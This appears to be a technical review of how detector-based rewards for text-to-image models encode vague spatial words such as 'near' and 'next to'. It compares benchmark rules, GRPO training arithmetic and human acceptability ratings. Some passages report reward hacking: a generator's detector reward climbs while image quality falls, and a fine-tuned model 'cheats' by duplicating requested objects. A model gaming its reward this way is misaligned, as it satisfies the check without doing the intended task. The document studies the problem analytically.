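# Specifying rewards for vague concepts: what research on "near", "next to" and "beside" shows about detector-based rewards

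## Vague words, object detectors and rewards: the background

A detector-based reward is a score that developers use to train image generators. An object detector, a program that finds and labels things in a picture, locates the objects the prompt asks for. A fixed rule then checks their positions, and training adjusts the generator to produce pictures that pass the check more often. The rule has to translate ordinary words into geometry. For the prompt "a cup next to a plate", someone must decide in advance how the rectangles around the cup and the plate have to be positioned to count as "next to" each other.

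Speakers don't settle in advance exactly when words such as "near" and "next to" apply. Linguists and psychologists have measured how people judge these words for decades, and the judgements come in degrees. They also shift with the size of the objects, what else is in the scene, where the viewer stands and what the objects are for. People who write reward rules rarely cite this work, and linguists and psychologists rarely cite work on reward rules.

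Reinforcement learning on an automatically checked reward has become a common last step in training image generators (Bhatnagar, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, 2026). One such method, Flow-GRPO, took its reward from the detector of GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. It raised the GenEval score of the model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Because the same rule determined both the reward and the score, the increase shows that more pictures satisfy the rule. The number that satisfy the prompt may not have risen as much, depending on how well the rule fits the prompt's words.

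### From the prompt to a number

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a sentence. It is trained on a very large set of captioned images, and it starts each picture from a random state, so the same sentence gives a different result every time. For "a cup next to a plate", one picture may show the cup touching the plate's rim, another may show the cup at the far end of the table, and a third may have no plate.

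*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method for computing a reward from such pictures. Before training starts, a language model lists the objects in each prompt, here "cup" and "plate". The image model then generates a picture, and GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts object names as queries, searches the picture for them. For each object it finds, it returns a confidence score and a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle around the object. The rule then uses only the boxes, so it can't take into account the cup's handle, the shadow under the plate or the surface they stand on.

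Detector-based rewards rely mainly on two measurements. One is the distance between the centres of the boxes, which represent the objects' positions. The other is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels that overlap in a strip 20 pixels wide share 2,000 pixels and cover 18,000 together, so their IoU is about 0.11. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. IoU is useful for detecting overlap, but it is 0 for all boxes that do not touch, so it cannot distinguish a small gap from a large one.

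A rule turns the measurements into a score. For "next to", *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for prompts that combine several objects and properties, compares the distance between the two objects' centres with a threshold. The reward of Jiang and colleagues combines the spatial score, weighted 0.6, with a score for the mere presence of the objects, weighted 0.4, so a picture with both objects in a plainly wrong arrangement still scores 0.4. The cup and plate example needs only the simplest version, in which a picture scores 1 if the centres lie within the threshold and 0 otherwise.

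### From the number to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may have learned a good deal about the phrase "next to" from captions earlier in training, but its only new information at this stage comes from the reward, since nobody shows it a correct picture of, for example, a cup next to a plate.

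Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that its inventors first applied to language models. It draws several pictures for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. Jiang and colleagues use groups of eight. If picture *i* has the reward $R_i$ and the group has *G* members, the advantage of the picture is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

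that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and pictures with a negative one less likely. Two brakes keep the changes small. GRPO clips the effect of any single update, and a penalty term grows as the model drifts away from a fixed reference model. The method needs an element of chance in how the model draws, since eight identical pictures would offer nothing to compare. For generators that build a picture by removing noise in steps, Flow-GRPO supplies the chance by making those steps random.

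Suppose five of the eight pictures pass the "next to" rule and three fail. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing picture gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. If only one picture passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, while the other seven get about −0.38 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

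For a word like "next to", this arithmetic puts a cup one pixel inside the threshold and a cup one pixel outside it on opposite sides of the group mean, although no viewer could tell the pictures apart. The formula also magnifies rare passes, so when a prompt is hard for the model and the rule passes only one picture, by mistake, that picture receives the largest push available in its group.

### What makes "next to" vague

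In "the cup is next to the plate", the cup is the located object and the plate is the reference object. Linguists also call them figure and ground, and the two roles are not interchangeable. *Modeling Semantics and Pragmatics of Spatial Prepositions via Hierarchical Common-Sense Primitives* (Platonov, Yang and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the linguist Annette Herskovits, in which a bicycle can be near Mary's house, but it is odd to say that Mary's house is near the bicycle. The distance is the same in both sentences, so a rule based only on distance has to give them the same score.

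Proximity words, such as "near", "next to" and "beside", describe how close things are, while direction words include "above" and "left of". Of the seven phrases that Huang and colleagues use for two-dimensional spatial relations, three concern proximity ("next to", "near", "on the side of") and four concern direction. An obvious first test for a direction word is to compare the horizontal or vertical coordinates of the two objects' centres. Proximity words have no such obvious test, so whoever writes the rule has to pick a distance.

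Any choice of distance faces the problem that "next to" is vague, which means it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary that competent speakers recognise. When the cup is a centimetre from the plate, it is next to it. If someone moves the cup away a millimetre at a time to the other end of a banquet table, it is clearly no longer next to the plate, yet no single millimetre seems to make the difference. Philosophers call these steps a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap, because the classic version removes grains from a heap one by one.

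Vagueness is different from dependence on context, though the two are easy to confuse. Two houses can be "next to" each other across a gap that would be too wide for two cups, and a rule could allow for this by measuring distance in units of object size. But even when the table, the cup, the plate and the purpose of the sentence are fixed, there are borderline positions where people hesitate or disagree.

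Platonov and colleagues hold that a word's vagueness is the variation in people's judgements about whether it applies. On their view, a good model estimates the probability that an arbitrary judge would accept the word. This makes vagueness measurable, which is a great advantage for comparing words with rules. But it doesn't distinguish a position that splits speakers into two confident camps from one that leaves every speaker unsure.

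An operational rule is the measurable test that replaces the concept in a reward or a benchmark. If the test has a threshold, it draws a line somewhere along the sorites series. The line does less harm where speakers would accept either answer, because either verdict is defensible there. It does more harm if it runs through clear cases, so that the rule rejects cups that everybody would call next to the plate or accepts cups that nobody would. A rule can also leave some cases undecided. *Spatial-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about scenes, uses a geometric rule for "left" and "right" that requires a sideways difference of at least 30 centimetres, or about a third of that on a tabletop, and counts anything smaller as ambiguous. A rule can therefore include a borderline zone even for a direction word, where comparing two coordinates would always give an answer.

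### Detection error and definition error

A detector-based reward can go wrong in two ways. In a detection error, a box is wrong or missing, for example because the detector misses the plate or mistakes a saucer for it. In a definition error, the boxes are correct but the verdict is still wrong.

*Why Settle for Mid* (Rezaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a definition error. The prompt specifies a dog to the right of a tree. In the picture the dog is not to the right of the tree, but the tree spreads so far sideways that the centre of its box lies to the left of the dog's centre, and a metric that compares centres therefore marks the picture as correct. A perfect detector would return the same box, so the metric would still be wrong. For "next to", *SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) describes two students who appear close together in a photograph but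 may not be next to each other, because a third student is between them. A rule that measures only the first two students' boxes cannot account for the third.

A researcher can tell the errors apart by supplying correct boxes and checking the verdict again. Yang and colleagues designed their dataset of 17,498 spatial relations for this purpose, giving the name and box of each object so that a system has to judge only the relation. Other benchmarks separate detection from the relation less completely. According to *InfSplign* (2025), VISOR reports how often the detector finds both objects and, separately, how often the relation holds in the pictures where it finds both. This keeps missing plates out of the second figure, but the dog and the tree would still pass. *SpatialBench-UC* (2026) lets its checker answer "undecidable" as well as pass or fail, and warns against treating a pass as ground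 truth unless human labels support it.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of error have different remedies. Better detectors reduce detection errors, and will probably keep doing so without any effort from the people who write rewards, but they don't fix definition errors. A bounding box is also a simplification. The box around the spreading tree is correct, but it is a poor guide to where the tree stands. This is a definition error, because whoever wrote the rule chose to represent the tree by the centre of a rectangle.

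Either kind of error can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator on a detector reward alone. The reward rose steadily while scores for image quality and predicted human preference fell, and the pictures became simpler and more centred on the objects. A definition error can also do damage without such a decline. If a rule for "next to" is too strict, training may produce more pictures that people accept while teaching the model an oddly narrow meaning for the phrase.

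### Why spatial words make a good test case

Developers turn many vague instructions into rewards, such as requests for a polite reply or a short summary. When a rater's judgment of whether a reply is polite differs from a rule's result, it is hard to tell whether the difference is over what the reply contains or what politeness requires. These two sources of disagreement can be separated for "next to", because the positions of the objects can be measured without deciding whether the phrase applies. Platonov and colleagues did this with 52 furnished rooms built in a 3D graphics program, where the location and size of every object are known exactly, so any remaining disagreement is about the word. Generated pictures make this separation a little harder, because the position of every pixel is exact but how far a cup stands behind a plate is a matter of interpretation.

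The second advantage is that much of the human data already exists. Psychologists have long collected acceptability ratings, in which people score how well a phrase describes a scene, often from 1 to 9. They can use these ratings to draw spatial templates, which are maps of how acceptable a word is at each point around a reference object.

This raises two questions. Where do the rule and human judgement differ systematically, in ways that more data or a better detector would not fix? And which of these differences should we expect for vague concepts other than spatial words?

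A limited search of preprints found no study that scores a detector-based reward against human ratings of "near", "next to" or "beside", one word at a time. Such a study would give the most direct evidence on the first question. Without one, much of the answer has to be inferred by combining ratings that psychologists collected with rules that engineers wrote. This method can show which arrangements of objects a rule misjudges, but not how often those arrangements appear in generated pictures.

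Two studies offer partial evidence on how well rules for these words match human judgment. Huang and colleagues had three paid workers rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched their prompts, using 25 prompts from each category and two pictures per prompt. For 2D spatial relations, the detector rule's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings, where 1 means identical ordering. This was the highest correlation among the automatic metrics they compared, but it pools all seven phrases, so the rule could be doing well on "left" and badly on "near", or the reverse. The workers also rated the match as a whole, so a missing object would lower the score just as a misplaced one would. Platonov and colleagues report results for each word, and their rule-based models agreed with human annotations in 93% of test cases for "near" and 95% for "next to". Those models used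 exact 3D geometry instead of a detector's boxes and learned their parameters from people's annotations, whereas the T2I-CompBench++ rule applies one kind of centre-distance test to both words.

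## How a detector-based reward scores a spatial word

Before applying the distance test for "next to", software extracts two objects and a relation from the prompt, finds the objects in the picture and chooses one box for each. After the test, it combines the result with other scores and passes them to the training algorithm. Developers have made different choices at every step, so the same picture can pass in one system and fail in another.

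One example picture shows the differences. The cup's box runs from (100, 200) to (200, 300) and the plate's from (260, 210) to (380, 330), measured in pixels from the top left corner, so larger *y* values are lower in the picture. The boxes are 60 pixels apart, a little more than half the cup's width.

### From the prompt to two boxes

In the GenEval benchmark, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) avoid having to interpret prompts by building every position prompt from a template with slots for two objects and a relative position, and storing what the scoring program needs in a data file. Jiang and colleagues use prompts with freer wording and get the list of objects for each prompt from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. A mistake in that list affects the score of every picture the generator later draws for the prompt.

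Huang and colleagues pick the nouns for their spatial prompts at random from people, animals and things. For left, right, top and bottom, they also add a second prompt with the nouns swapped, so "a girl on the left of a horse" is paired with "a horse on the left of a girl".

The relation phrase then determines which rule is used. T2I-CompBench++ applies the same rule to "next to", "near" and "on the side of", so any difference in what speakers mean by them does not affect how the image is scored.

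The next step is to detect the objects. GenEval uses Mask2Former, a network trained on photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. Huang and colleagues use UniDet, which was trained on four detection datasets and so covers more of the nouns in their prompts. GenEval keeps every object detected with a confidence above 0.3, so the plate counts as present at 0.31 but absent at 0.29. For counting prompts, GenEval raises the cut-off to 0.9, because the detector tended to return surplus boxes when a picture held several objects of one kind. It keeps the cut-off at 0.3 for position prompts, so surplus boxes can still enter the spatial test.

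A spatial rule compares two boxes, but a picture may contain several objects of each kind. GenEval sets an upper limit on the number of objects only in its counting task, so three books and two laptops satisfy a prompt for a book and a laptop. If a system accepts any pair of boxes in the right relation, extra objects make a pass more likely. Three books and two laptops form six book-laptop pairs, and if each pair had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time.

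*ESPLoRA* (Rigo, Stornaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes image generators on pictures that pass a geometric check. Its software recorded "a person next to a person" in photographs that contained many people, and the paper reports that the fine-tuned model sometimes "cheats" by drawing the requested objects several times. The reward in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) lowers the score for every extra copy of a requested object, which removes the incentive to draw duplicates.

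Once each object has one box, most rules use only the boxes' centres. The cup's centre is (150, 250) and the plate's is (320, 270), so they are 170 pixels apart horizontally, 20 vertically and $\sqrt{170^2+20^2} \approx 171$ in a straight line. The objects' sizes and the 60-pixel gap between them don't affect the score unless the rule also uses them.

### Rules for "left"

Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*, proposed the VISOR metric after finding that existing scores, such as those for photorealism and for similarity between image and text, were insensitive to spatial relations. Ghosh and colleagues describe the rule they inherited from this and other earlier work as a comparison of centres. Object A is left of object B if $x_A < x_B$, and above it if $y_A < y_B$, even if the difference is one pixel. Under this rule,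 the cup in the example is left of the plate and, by 20 pixels, also above it, though few people would describe two objects at almost the same height that way.

Ghosh and colleagues changed the rule because generators often draw objects that overlap or merge, and people then see neither as offset from the other. GenEval requires a minimum offset in proportion to the boxes. With widths $w_A$ and $w_B$, A is left of B if

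$$x_A < x_B - c\,(w_A + w_B), \qquad c = 0.1,$$

and the vertical test uses heights in the same way. They chose the value of *c* that agreed best with human annotators. (The printed line for "above" has its inequality sign the wrong way round, but the other three lines make the intention clear.) The cup and the plate are 100 and 120 pixels wide, so the minimum is 22 pixels, and the cup is left of the plate by a wide margin. The vertical minimum is also 22 pixels, which means that the cup no longer counts as above the plate. The rule is also stricter about objects like the spreading tree that Rezaei and colleagues describe: if the tree is 400 pixels wide and the dog 100, their centres have to be more than 50 pixels apart.

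In T2I-CompBench++ the first object is on the left of the second if three conditions hold:

$$x_1 < x_2, \qquad |x_1 - x_2| > |y_1 - y_2|, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} < 0.1.$$

The second condition assigns each arrangement to the axis with the larger offset. If a cup is 100 pixels to the left of a plate and 101 pixels higher, it counts as above the plate but not left of it. GenEval can count it as both, and its instructions to annotators also allow both answers.

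Another definition error comes from the IoU condition, which is meant to exclude overlapping objects but misses a common case, a small box wholly inside a large one. The IoU of two such boxes is the ratio of their areas, so a cup whose box takes up 5% of a table's box has an IoU of 0.05 with the table. If the cup stands on the left half of the tabletop, and its centre is further from the table's centre sideways than vertically, the rule passes it as being "on the left of" the table.

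Each of these rules defines a region around the reference object, which can be described by the angle between the horizontal and the line from the plate's centre to the cup's. VISOR's "left" extends almost 90 degrees above and below the horizontal, and T2I-CompBench++'s extends 45 degrees. The rule in *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares prompts with and without negation, lies between them. It measures the offset between the centres of the objects' outlines, reduces it slightly to allow for their size, divides by the distance between the centres and requires a result above 0.45. When the objects are small compared with the distance between them, the limit is about 63 degrees. A cup up and to the left of the plate at 60 degrees is therefore "left" under VISOR and *NegT2IBench* but not under T2I-CompBench++.

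Rigo and colleagues gave up centres and compared edges instead. They wanted to find relations in photographs without knowing beforehand which relation to look for. When they tried the T2I-CompBench rules for this, the same two objects often stood in several relations at once, which they considered too ambiguous for training data. In their rule, B1 is left of B2 if the boxes hardly overlap horizontally,

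$$x_{\min}^{2} - x_{\max}^{1} > -\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{\tau},$$

and if they are roughly level,

$$y_{\max}^{j} - y_{\max}^{k} < \frac{\min(h_1, h_2)}{\tau}, \qquad y_{\min}^{j} - y_{\min}^{k} > -\frac{\min(h_1, h_2)}{\tau}.$$

Here *j* is the larger box, *k* is the smaller one, and τ, which controls the strictness, is 3. The larger box may therefore extend past the smaller one by less than a third of the smaller box's height at the top and at the bottom. The plate's box reaches 30 pixels lower than the cup's, which is within the limit of 33.3 pixels, so the cup counts as left of the plate. If the plate were four pixels lower, the cup would count as neither left nor right of it.

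Under the two vertical limits, a box that is larger in both dimensions must be less than five thirds as tall as the other for either to count as left or right of the other. The rule therefore never counts a dog as left or right of a tall tree, wherever the dog stands. This does little harm when the rule selects photographs for training, because there are plenty of other photographs. But Rigo and colleagues score generated pictures with the same constraints, so a picture that correctly shows a dog to the left of a tall tree counts as a failure.

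The choice of rule also affects how people phrase prompts. Rigo and colleagues noticed that the generator Flux.1 does better on "top", "left" and "front" than on their opposites, so they added a step that rewrites "A right of B" as "B left of A". This step alone raised Flux.1's T2I-CompBench score for two-dimensional relations from 0.26 to 0.28. Both wordings describe the same geometry, and Rigo and colleagues treat them as identical in meaning, although the located object and the reference object swap roles.

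### Rules for "near" and "next to"

The position prompts in VISOR and GenEval use only left, right, above and below. A generator trained on GenEval's reward, as in Flow-GRPO, therefore gets no direct feedback on "near" or "next to", and GenEval scores don't measure how well the generator handles those words.

T2I-CompBench++ includes them. With a threshold *T*, its centre-distance test is

$$\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2} < T.$$

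With centres 171 pixels apart, the cup is near the plate if *T* is 200 and not near it if *T* is 150. Huang and colleagues give 0.1 as the IoU threshold for direction words, but for the proximity words they refer only to "a threshold", so anyone who rebuilds the metric has to choose a number. The software company Weights & Biases has its own version of the metric, and its documentation, *Spatial Relationship Metrics*, lists the distance threshold as a required setting with no default. Two groups could therefore publish scores for "next to" under the same metric name while defining the phrase differently.

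Whether the cup counts as near the plate depends on the unit of *T* as well as its value. If *T* is a fixed number of pixels, doubling the example picture's width and height puts the centres 342 pixels apart, and the cup no longer counts as near the plate although nothing in the scene has moved. Setting *T* as a share of the picture's width avoids this, but the result then depends on how closely the picture is cropped.

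A programmer also has to decide how to combine the horizontal and vertical distances. "Distance between the centres" most naturally means the straight-line distance, as in the formula above, but code can also check each axis separately. If both distances must be below *T*, the region around the plate becomes a square instead of a circle, which changes little. If only one must be below *T*, a cup at the left edge of the picture counts as near a plate at the right edge if they are at the same height, because their vertical distance is zero.

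ESPLoRA's rule for "next" has no distance threshold. One object is next to another if it is either left or right of it. The example passes, and it would still pass with the plate 400 pixels further to the right, because the formula for "left" limits how far the boxes may overlap but not the gap between them. Rigo and colleagues separately limited the distance between objects when they assembled their training data, so the photographs are probably better examples of "next to" than the formula suggests. The definition also brings back some of the ambiguity they wanted to remove, because every pair that satisfies "left" or "right" also satisfies "next".

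Two benchmarks from 2026 measure the gap between the objects themselves. *NegT2IBench* counts two objects as near each other if the smallest gap between their outlines is less than 0.75 times the mean of their equivalent radii. An object's equivalent radius is the radius of a circle with the same area. If the cup and the plate filled their boxes, their equivalent radii would be about 56 and 68 pixels, and the limit would be about 47 pixels. The gap is 60 pixels, so they aren't near each other. *NegT2IBench* defines "far from" as the exact opposite of "near", so the cup and the plate count as far from each other, even though the gap is about half the size of the cup. Enlarging the picture would not change this result, because the gap and the radii would grow in proportion.

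*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* defines "closer than" by comparing two distances, so it needs no threshold for what counts as close. The smaller distance must be at most 0.90 of the larger one and at least 4 pixels shorter. The benchmark also judges size only by comparing objects, because calibration with human judgements found no stable boundary for absolute size. Comparative rules are more defensible, but they don't apply to a request for a cup next to a plate, which mentions no third object for comparison.

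### Credit for the objects being there

The result of a spatial rule is rarely used as the training reward unchanged. In the simplest case, GenEval, a picture scores 1 if everything in the prompt is correct and 0 otherwise, so a picture with no plate gets the same score as one with the plate on the wrong side. For the proximity words, *InfSplign* reports that T2I-CompBench combines the positional score with the detector's confidence in each of the two objects. Two pictures with the same layout can therefore get different scores if the cup in one of them looks unusual and is detected with lower confidence.

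Written out in full, the 0.6 and 0.4 weighting of Jiang and colleagues is

$$R_{\mathrm{det}} = 0.6\,R_{\mathrm{spatial}} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{objects in the prompt}}.$$

$R_{\mathrm{spatial}}$ is 0 if the direction is wrong. If the direction is right, it is 1 when the relative distance between the objects is larger than a threshold, and otherwise it equals the objects' IoU.

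Using IoU in that last case can give overlapping objects a higher reward than objects separated by a small gap. Suppose the prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, and the cup starts far to the left and slides towards the plate. At first the reward is 1. When the cup comes within the threshold but has not yet reached the plate, the IoU is 0 and the reward falls to 0.4, the same as for a cup on the wrong side. As the boxes begin to overlap, the reward rises again, to about 0.47 at an IoU of 0.11.

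The formula also fits only direction words. "Next to" doesn't specify a direction, and a reward for distances above a threshold would encourage the model to move the cup away from the plate. Proximity words need a separate rule that accepts distances below the threshold, like the one in T2I-CompBench++.

Partial credit helps when a prompt is hard. Suppose all eight pictures in a group put the cup in the wrong place, and four of them also lack the plate. Under GenEval's scoring, every picture gets 0, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Under the formula of Jiang and colleagues, the four pictures with both objects score 0.4 and the others 0.2, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The model learns to draw the plate, but it learns nothing about where to put the cup until at least one picture gets that right.

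Jiang and colleagues then average the detector reward with other scores. Their released code accepts any combination of four: a model of human preferences, a model that answers questions about the picture, the detector, and a model that judges whether the picture matches the whole prompt. Their final system uses the first three, so the spatial result can change the average by at most 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. This small share can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to the whole group. If the other two scores are the same for all eight pictures, and every picture contains both objects, the spatial rule alone determines which pictures become more likely. It loses influence only when the other scores vary within the group.

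### Training without reinforcement learning

Developers used scores of this kind for training before GRPO became common. Huang and colleagues published the first version of their benchmark in 2023 together with a method called GORS, short for "Generative mOdel finetuning with Reward-driven Sample selection". The generator, Stable Diffusion v2, draws several pictures for each training prompt. The benchmark's metrics score them, and the method discards every picture whose score *s* is below a threshold. The generator then trains on the rest with the loss

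$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,s \cdot \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

Apart from the factor *s*, this is how such a generator normally learns. The training program adds random noise ε to a compressed version of a picture, and the model $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts that noise from the noisy version $z_t$, the time step *t* and the prompt *y*. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Multiplying it by *s* gives a picture with a score of 0.9 one and a half times the weight of one with a score of 0.6.

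A wrong verdict affects GORS and GRPO differently. If the rule wrongly fails a good picture of a cup next to a plate, GORS leaves it out of the training data, whereas GRPO may make pictures like it less likely. If the rule wrongly passes a bad picture, both methods reinforce it, and GORS trains on it as a correct illustration of the phrase. A rule that is too strict is therefore less harmful in GORS than in GRPO, provided enough pictures pass for the model to learn from.

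Huang and colleagues saw a problem in using the same metric to select training pictures and to evaluate the trained model. They made a second version, GORS-unbiased, which selects pictures with different scorers. For spatial prompts it uses GLIP, another detector, which protects the evaluation from mistakes peculiar to UniDet. But if both detectors are used with the same geometric definition of "next to", an error in that definition affects both selection and evaluation.

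Rigo and colleagues use their edge rule as an unweighted filter. Flux.1 generates pictures from their prompts, and only pictures that satisfy every relation in the prompt go into the training set, which includes 2,157 prompts with "next" as the only relation. They test the fine-tuned models with the same rule on unseen prompts, and separately on T2I-CompBench. T2I-CompBench is the more independent test for "next to" because it measures the distance between centres, which the edge rule ignores.

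## Graded acceptability and the sharp threshold

Most geometric rules for spatial words give only a pass or a fail. But when people rate the same arrangements on a scale, their scores fall gradually as the objects move away from the best position. Psychologists have measured this decline since the 1990s, usually with very plain pictures.

### Ratings for "near"

In 1996 Logan and Sadler published a procedure that researchers still use. As Costello and Kelleher (2006) describe it in *Spatial Prepositions in Context*, the letter O was at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid, and the letter X was in one of the other 48 cells. People read a sentence such as "The X is near to the O" and rated how well it described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). The study used ten phrases, including "next to", "near to" and "far from" as well as direction words such as "above"; Gapp (1995) lists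 them in *Angle, Distance, Shape, and their Relationship to Projective Relations*. The letters have no function and the background is empty, so the ratings depend mainly on position.

These are the mean ratings for "near to", which Costello and Kelleher reprint, rounded to one decimal place:

| Position of the X | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | Same column | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
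| 3 above | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 above | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 above | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Same row | 4.5 | 5.9 | 8.5 | O | 7.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 below | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 below | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 below | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The four positions directly beside, above and below the O average 8.0. The average falls to 5.4 two cells away in the same directions and to 3.8 three cells away. The corners average 1.9, so some people gave even those positions more than the lowest score.

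In such bare scenes, "near" depends almost entirely on distance. Costello and Kelleher had 12 people rate the word for coloured shapes at six distances. When no third shape was present, distance alone had a correlation of 0.95 with the mean ratings. This supports the decision in T2I-CompBench++ to measure distance, whether or not its threshold is right. Direction may also matter a little. Costello and Kelleher describe the ratings as declining in much the same way on all sides, but in the table an X three cells to the side has an average rating of 4.5, while an X three cells above or below averages 3.1. People may find it more natural to call objects near when they are side by side, or the cells may have been taller than they were wide.

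### Ratings for direction words

On a square grid, moving the X to another cell usually changes both its distance from the O and its angle. Gapp separated the two by placing objects along lines radiating from the reference object. A small red square appeared at 0, 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees from the ideal direction and at one of four distances, from 130 to 460 pixels. Twenty students used a slider to rate, from 0 to 1, how well a German preposition, such as the equivalent of "right of" or "above", described the picture.

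The ratings fell in a straight line as the angle grew, from 1 in the ideal direction towards 0 at 90 degrees. Distance had no significant effect overall, so an object far away but exactly to the right is as good an example of "right of" as a close one.

Gapp's line can be used to compare the rules for "left" in the image benchmarks. T2I-CompBench++ sets its limit at 45 degrees, where the line gives a rating of about 0.5. The rating falls to 0.3 at the limit in *NegT2IBench*, roughly 63 degrees, and to almost 0 at VISOR's limit, just short of 90 degrees. The comparison is rough because Gapp's students rated German words and plain squares, but it suggests that the strictest rule rejects pictures that people find moderately acceptable and the loosest accepts pictures that they find very poor.

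Gapp also varied the reference object. People accepted a word over a larger area when the object extended further at right angles to the word's direction, so a lamp off to one side of a table's centre is a better example of "above" when the table is wide. Distance also had a small effect when the two objects were very close together. Gapp traced this to measuring angles from the reference object's centre. When he measured them from its nearest corner instead, the angles varied in the same way as the ratings. Any rule that compares centres has the same problem at close range.

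### Good, acceptable and bad regions

Logan and Sadler explained such ratings with spatial templates. *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension* (Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle, 2016) summarises their theory, in which a person first links the words to the two objects. The person then lays a reference frame over the reference object, with an origin, an orientation, a direction and a scale, and aligns the word's template with this frame. Finally, the person judges how well the located object's position fits the template.

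A template has a good region, an acceptable region and a bad region. For "above", the good region lies straight up from the reference object, the acceptable region extends to either side, and the bad region begins at about 90 degrees from the vertical. As Gapp points out, the good and acceptable regions blend into each other, but Logan and Sadler did not specify how. For "near to", the ratings in the table suggest rings around the O that blend just as gradually.

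Benchmarks tend to count any position in the acceptable region as a pass. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It treats the half-circle around the ideal direction as acceptable, and an answer is correct if the model gives the relation a probability above 0.5 inside that half-circle and no more than 0.5 outside it. The paper also notes, citing Franklin and colleagues (1995), that the regions people accept are neither separate 90-degree quarters nor overlapping 180-degree halves, and that they vary with the person and the situation. T2I-CompBench++ uses quarters, and VISOR uses halves.

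### The attentional vector sum model

Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception*, supplied the missing formula for direction words, the attentional vector sum model. It calculates a rating for "above" from the outline of the reference object and the position of the located object, which it reduces to a single point. Kluth and colleagues set out the calculation in full. In what follows, *y* increases upwards.

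The model first finds a focus of attention *F*. This is the point on top of the reference object that lies directly below the located object, or as close to directly below it as possible. Every point *i* of the reference object then receives an amount of attention

$$a_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i}{\lambda\sigma}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the point's distance from *F*, σ is the distance from *F* to the located object, and λ is a parameter that researchers fit to the ratings. Attention is greatest at *F* and fades with distance from it. It fades quickly if the located object is close and slowly if it is far away.

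Next, the model draws an arrow $\vec v_i$ from each point to the located object, multiplies it by the attention at that point and adds all the arrows together:

$$\vec D = \sum_i a_i \vec v_i .$$

The angle δ between this sum and the vertical gives a first rating, $g(\delta) = \text{slope}\cdot\delta + \text{intercept}$, which falls as the angle grows. The model multiplies it by a height term,

$$h(y) = \tfrac12\big[\operatorname{sig}(y - y_{\text{high}}, k) + \operatorname{sig}(y - y_{\text{low}}, 1)\big], \qquad \operatorname{sig}(x,k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}},$$

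in which *y* is the height of the located object, $y_{\text{high}}$ and $y_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest points along the top of the reference object, and *k* sets how steeply the first part rises. The height term is close to 1 well above the reference object and close to 0 well below its top. The final rating is $g(\delta)\cdot h(y)$.

The vector sum model often gives a different result from a comparison of centres. Suppose a lamp hangs 100 pixels above a long, thin shelf that is 400 pixels wide, 150 pixels to the left of the shelf's middle. The line from the shelf's centre to the lamp leans 56 degrees from the vertical, so T2I-CompBench++ counts the lamp as left of the shelf and not above it. In the vector sum model, the focus is the point of the shelf directly below the lamp. With Kluth and colleagues' value of λ, 0.189, attention falls to about a third of its peak within 19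 pixels of that point. The summed arrow therefore leans less than 2 degrees from the vertical, and the lamp gets nearly the highest possible rating for "above". If the lamp hung much higher, attention would spread along the shelf, and the arrow would turn towards the line from the shelf's centre.

The height term corrects the opposite mistake. Suppose a cup is to the left of a plate, and its centre is 20 pixels higher than the plate's centre but 40 pixels lower than the plate's top. VISOR's rule counts the cup as above the plate, but the height term is about 0.02, so the model's rating for "above" is close to zero.

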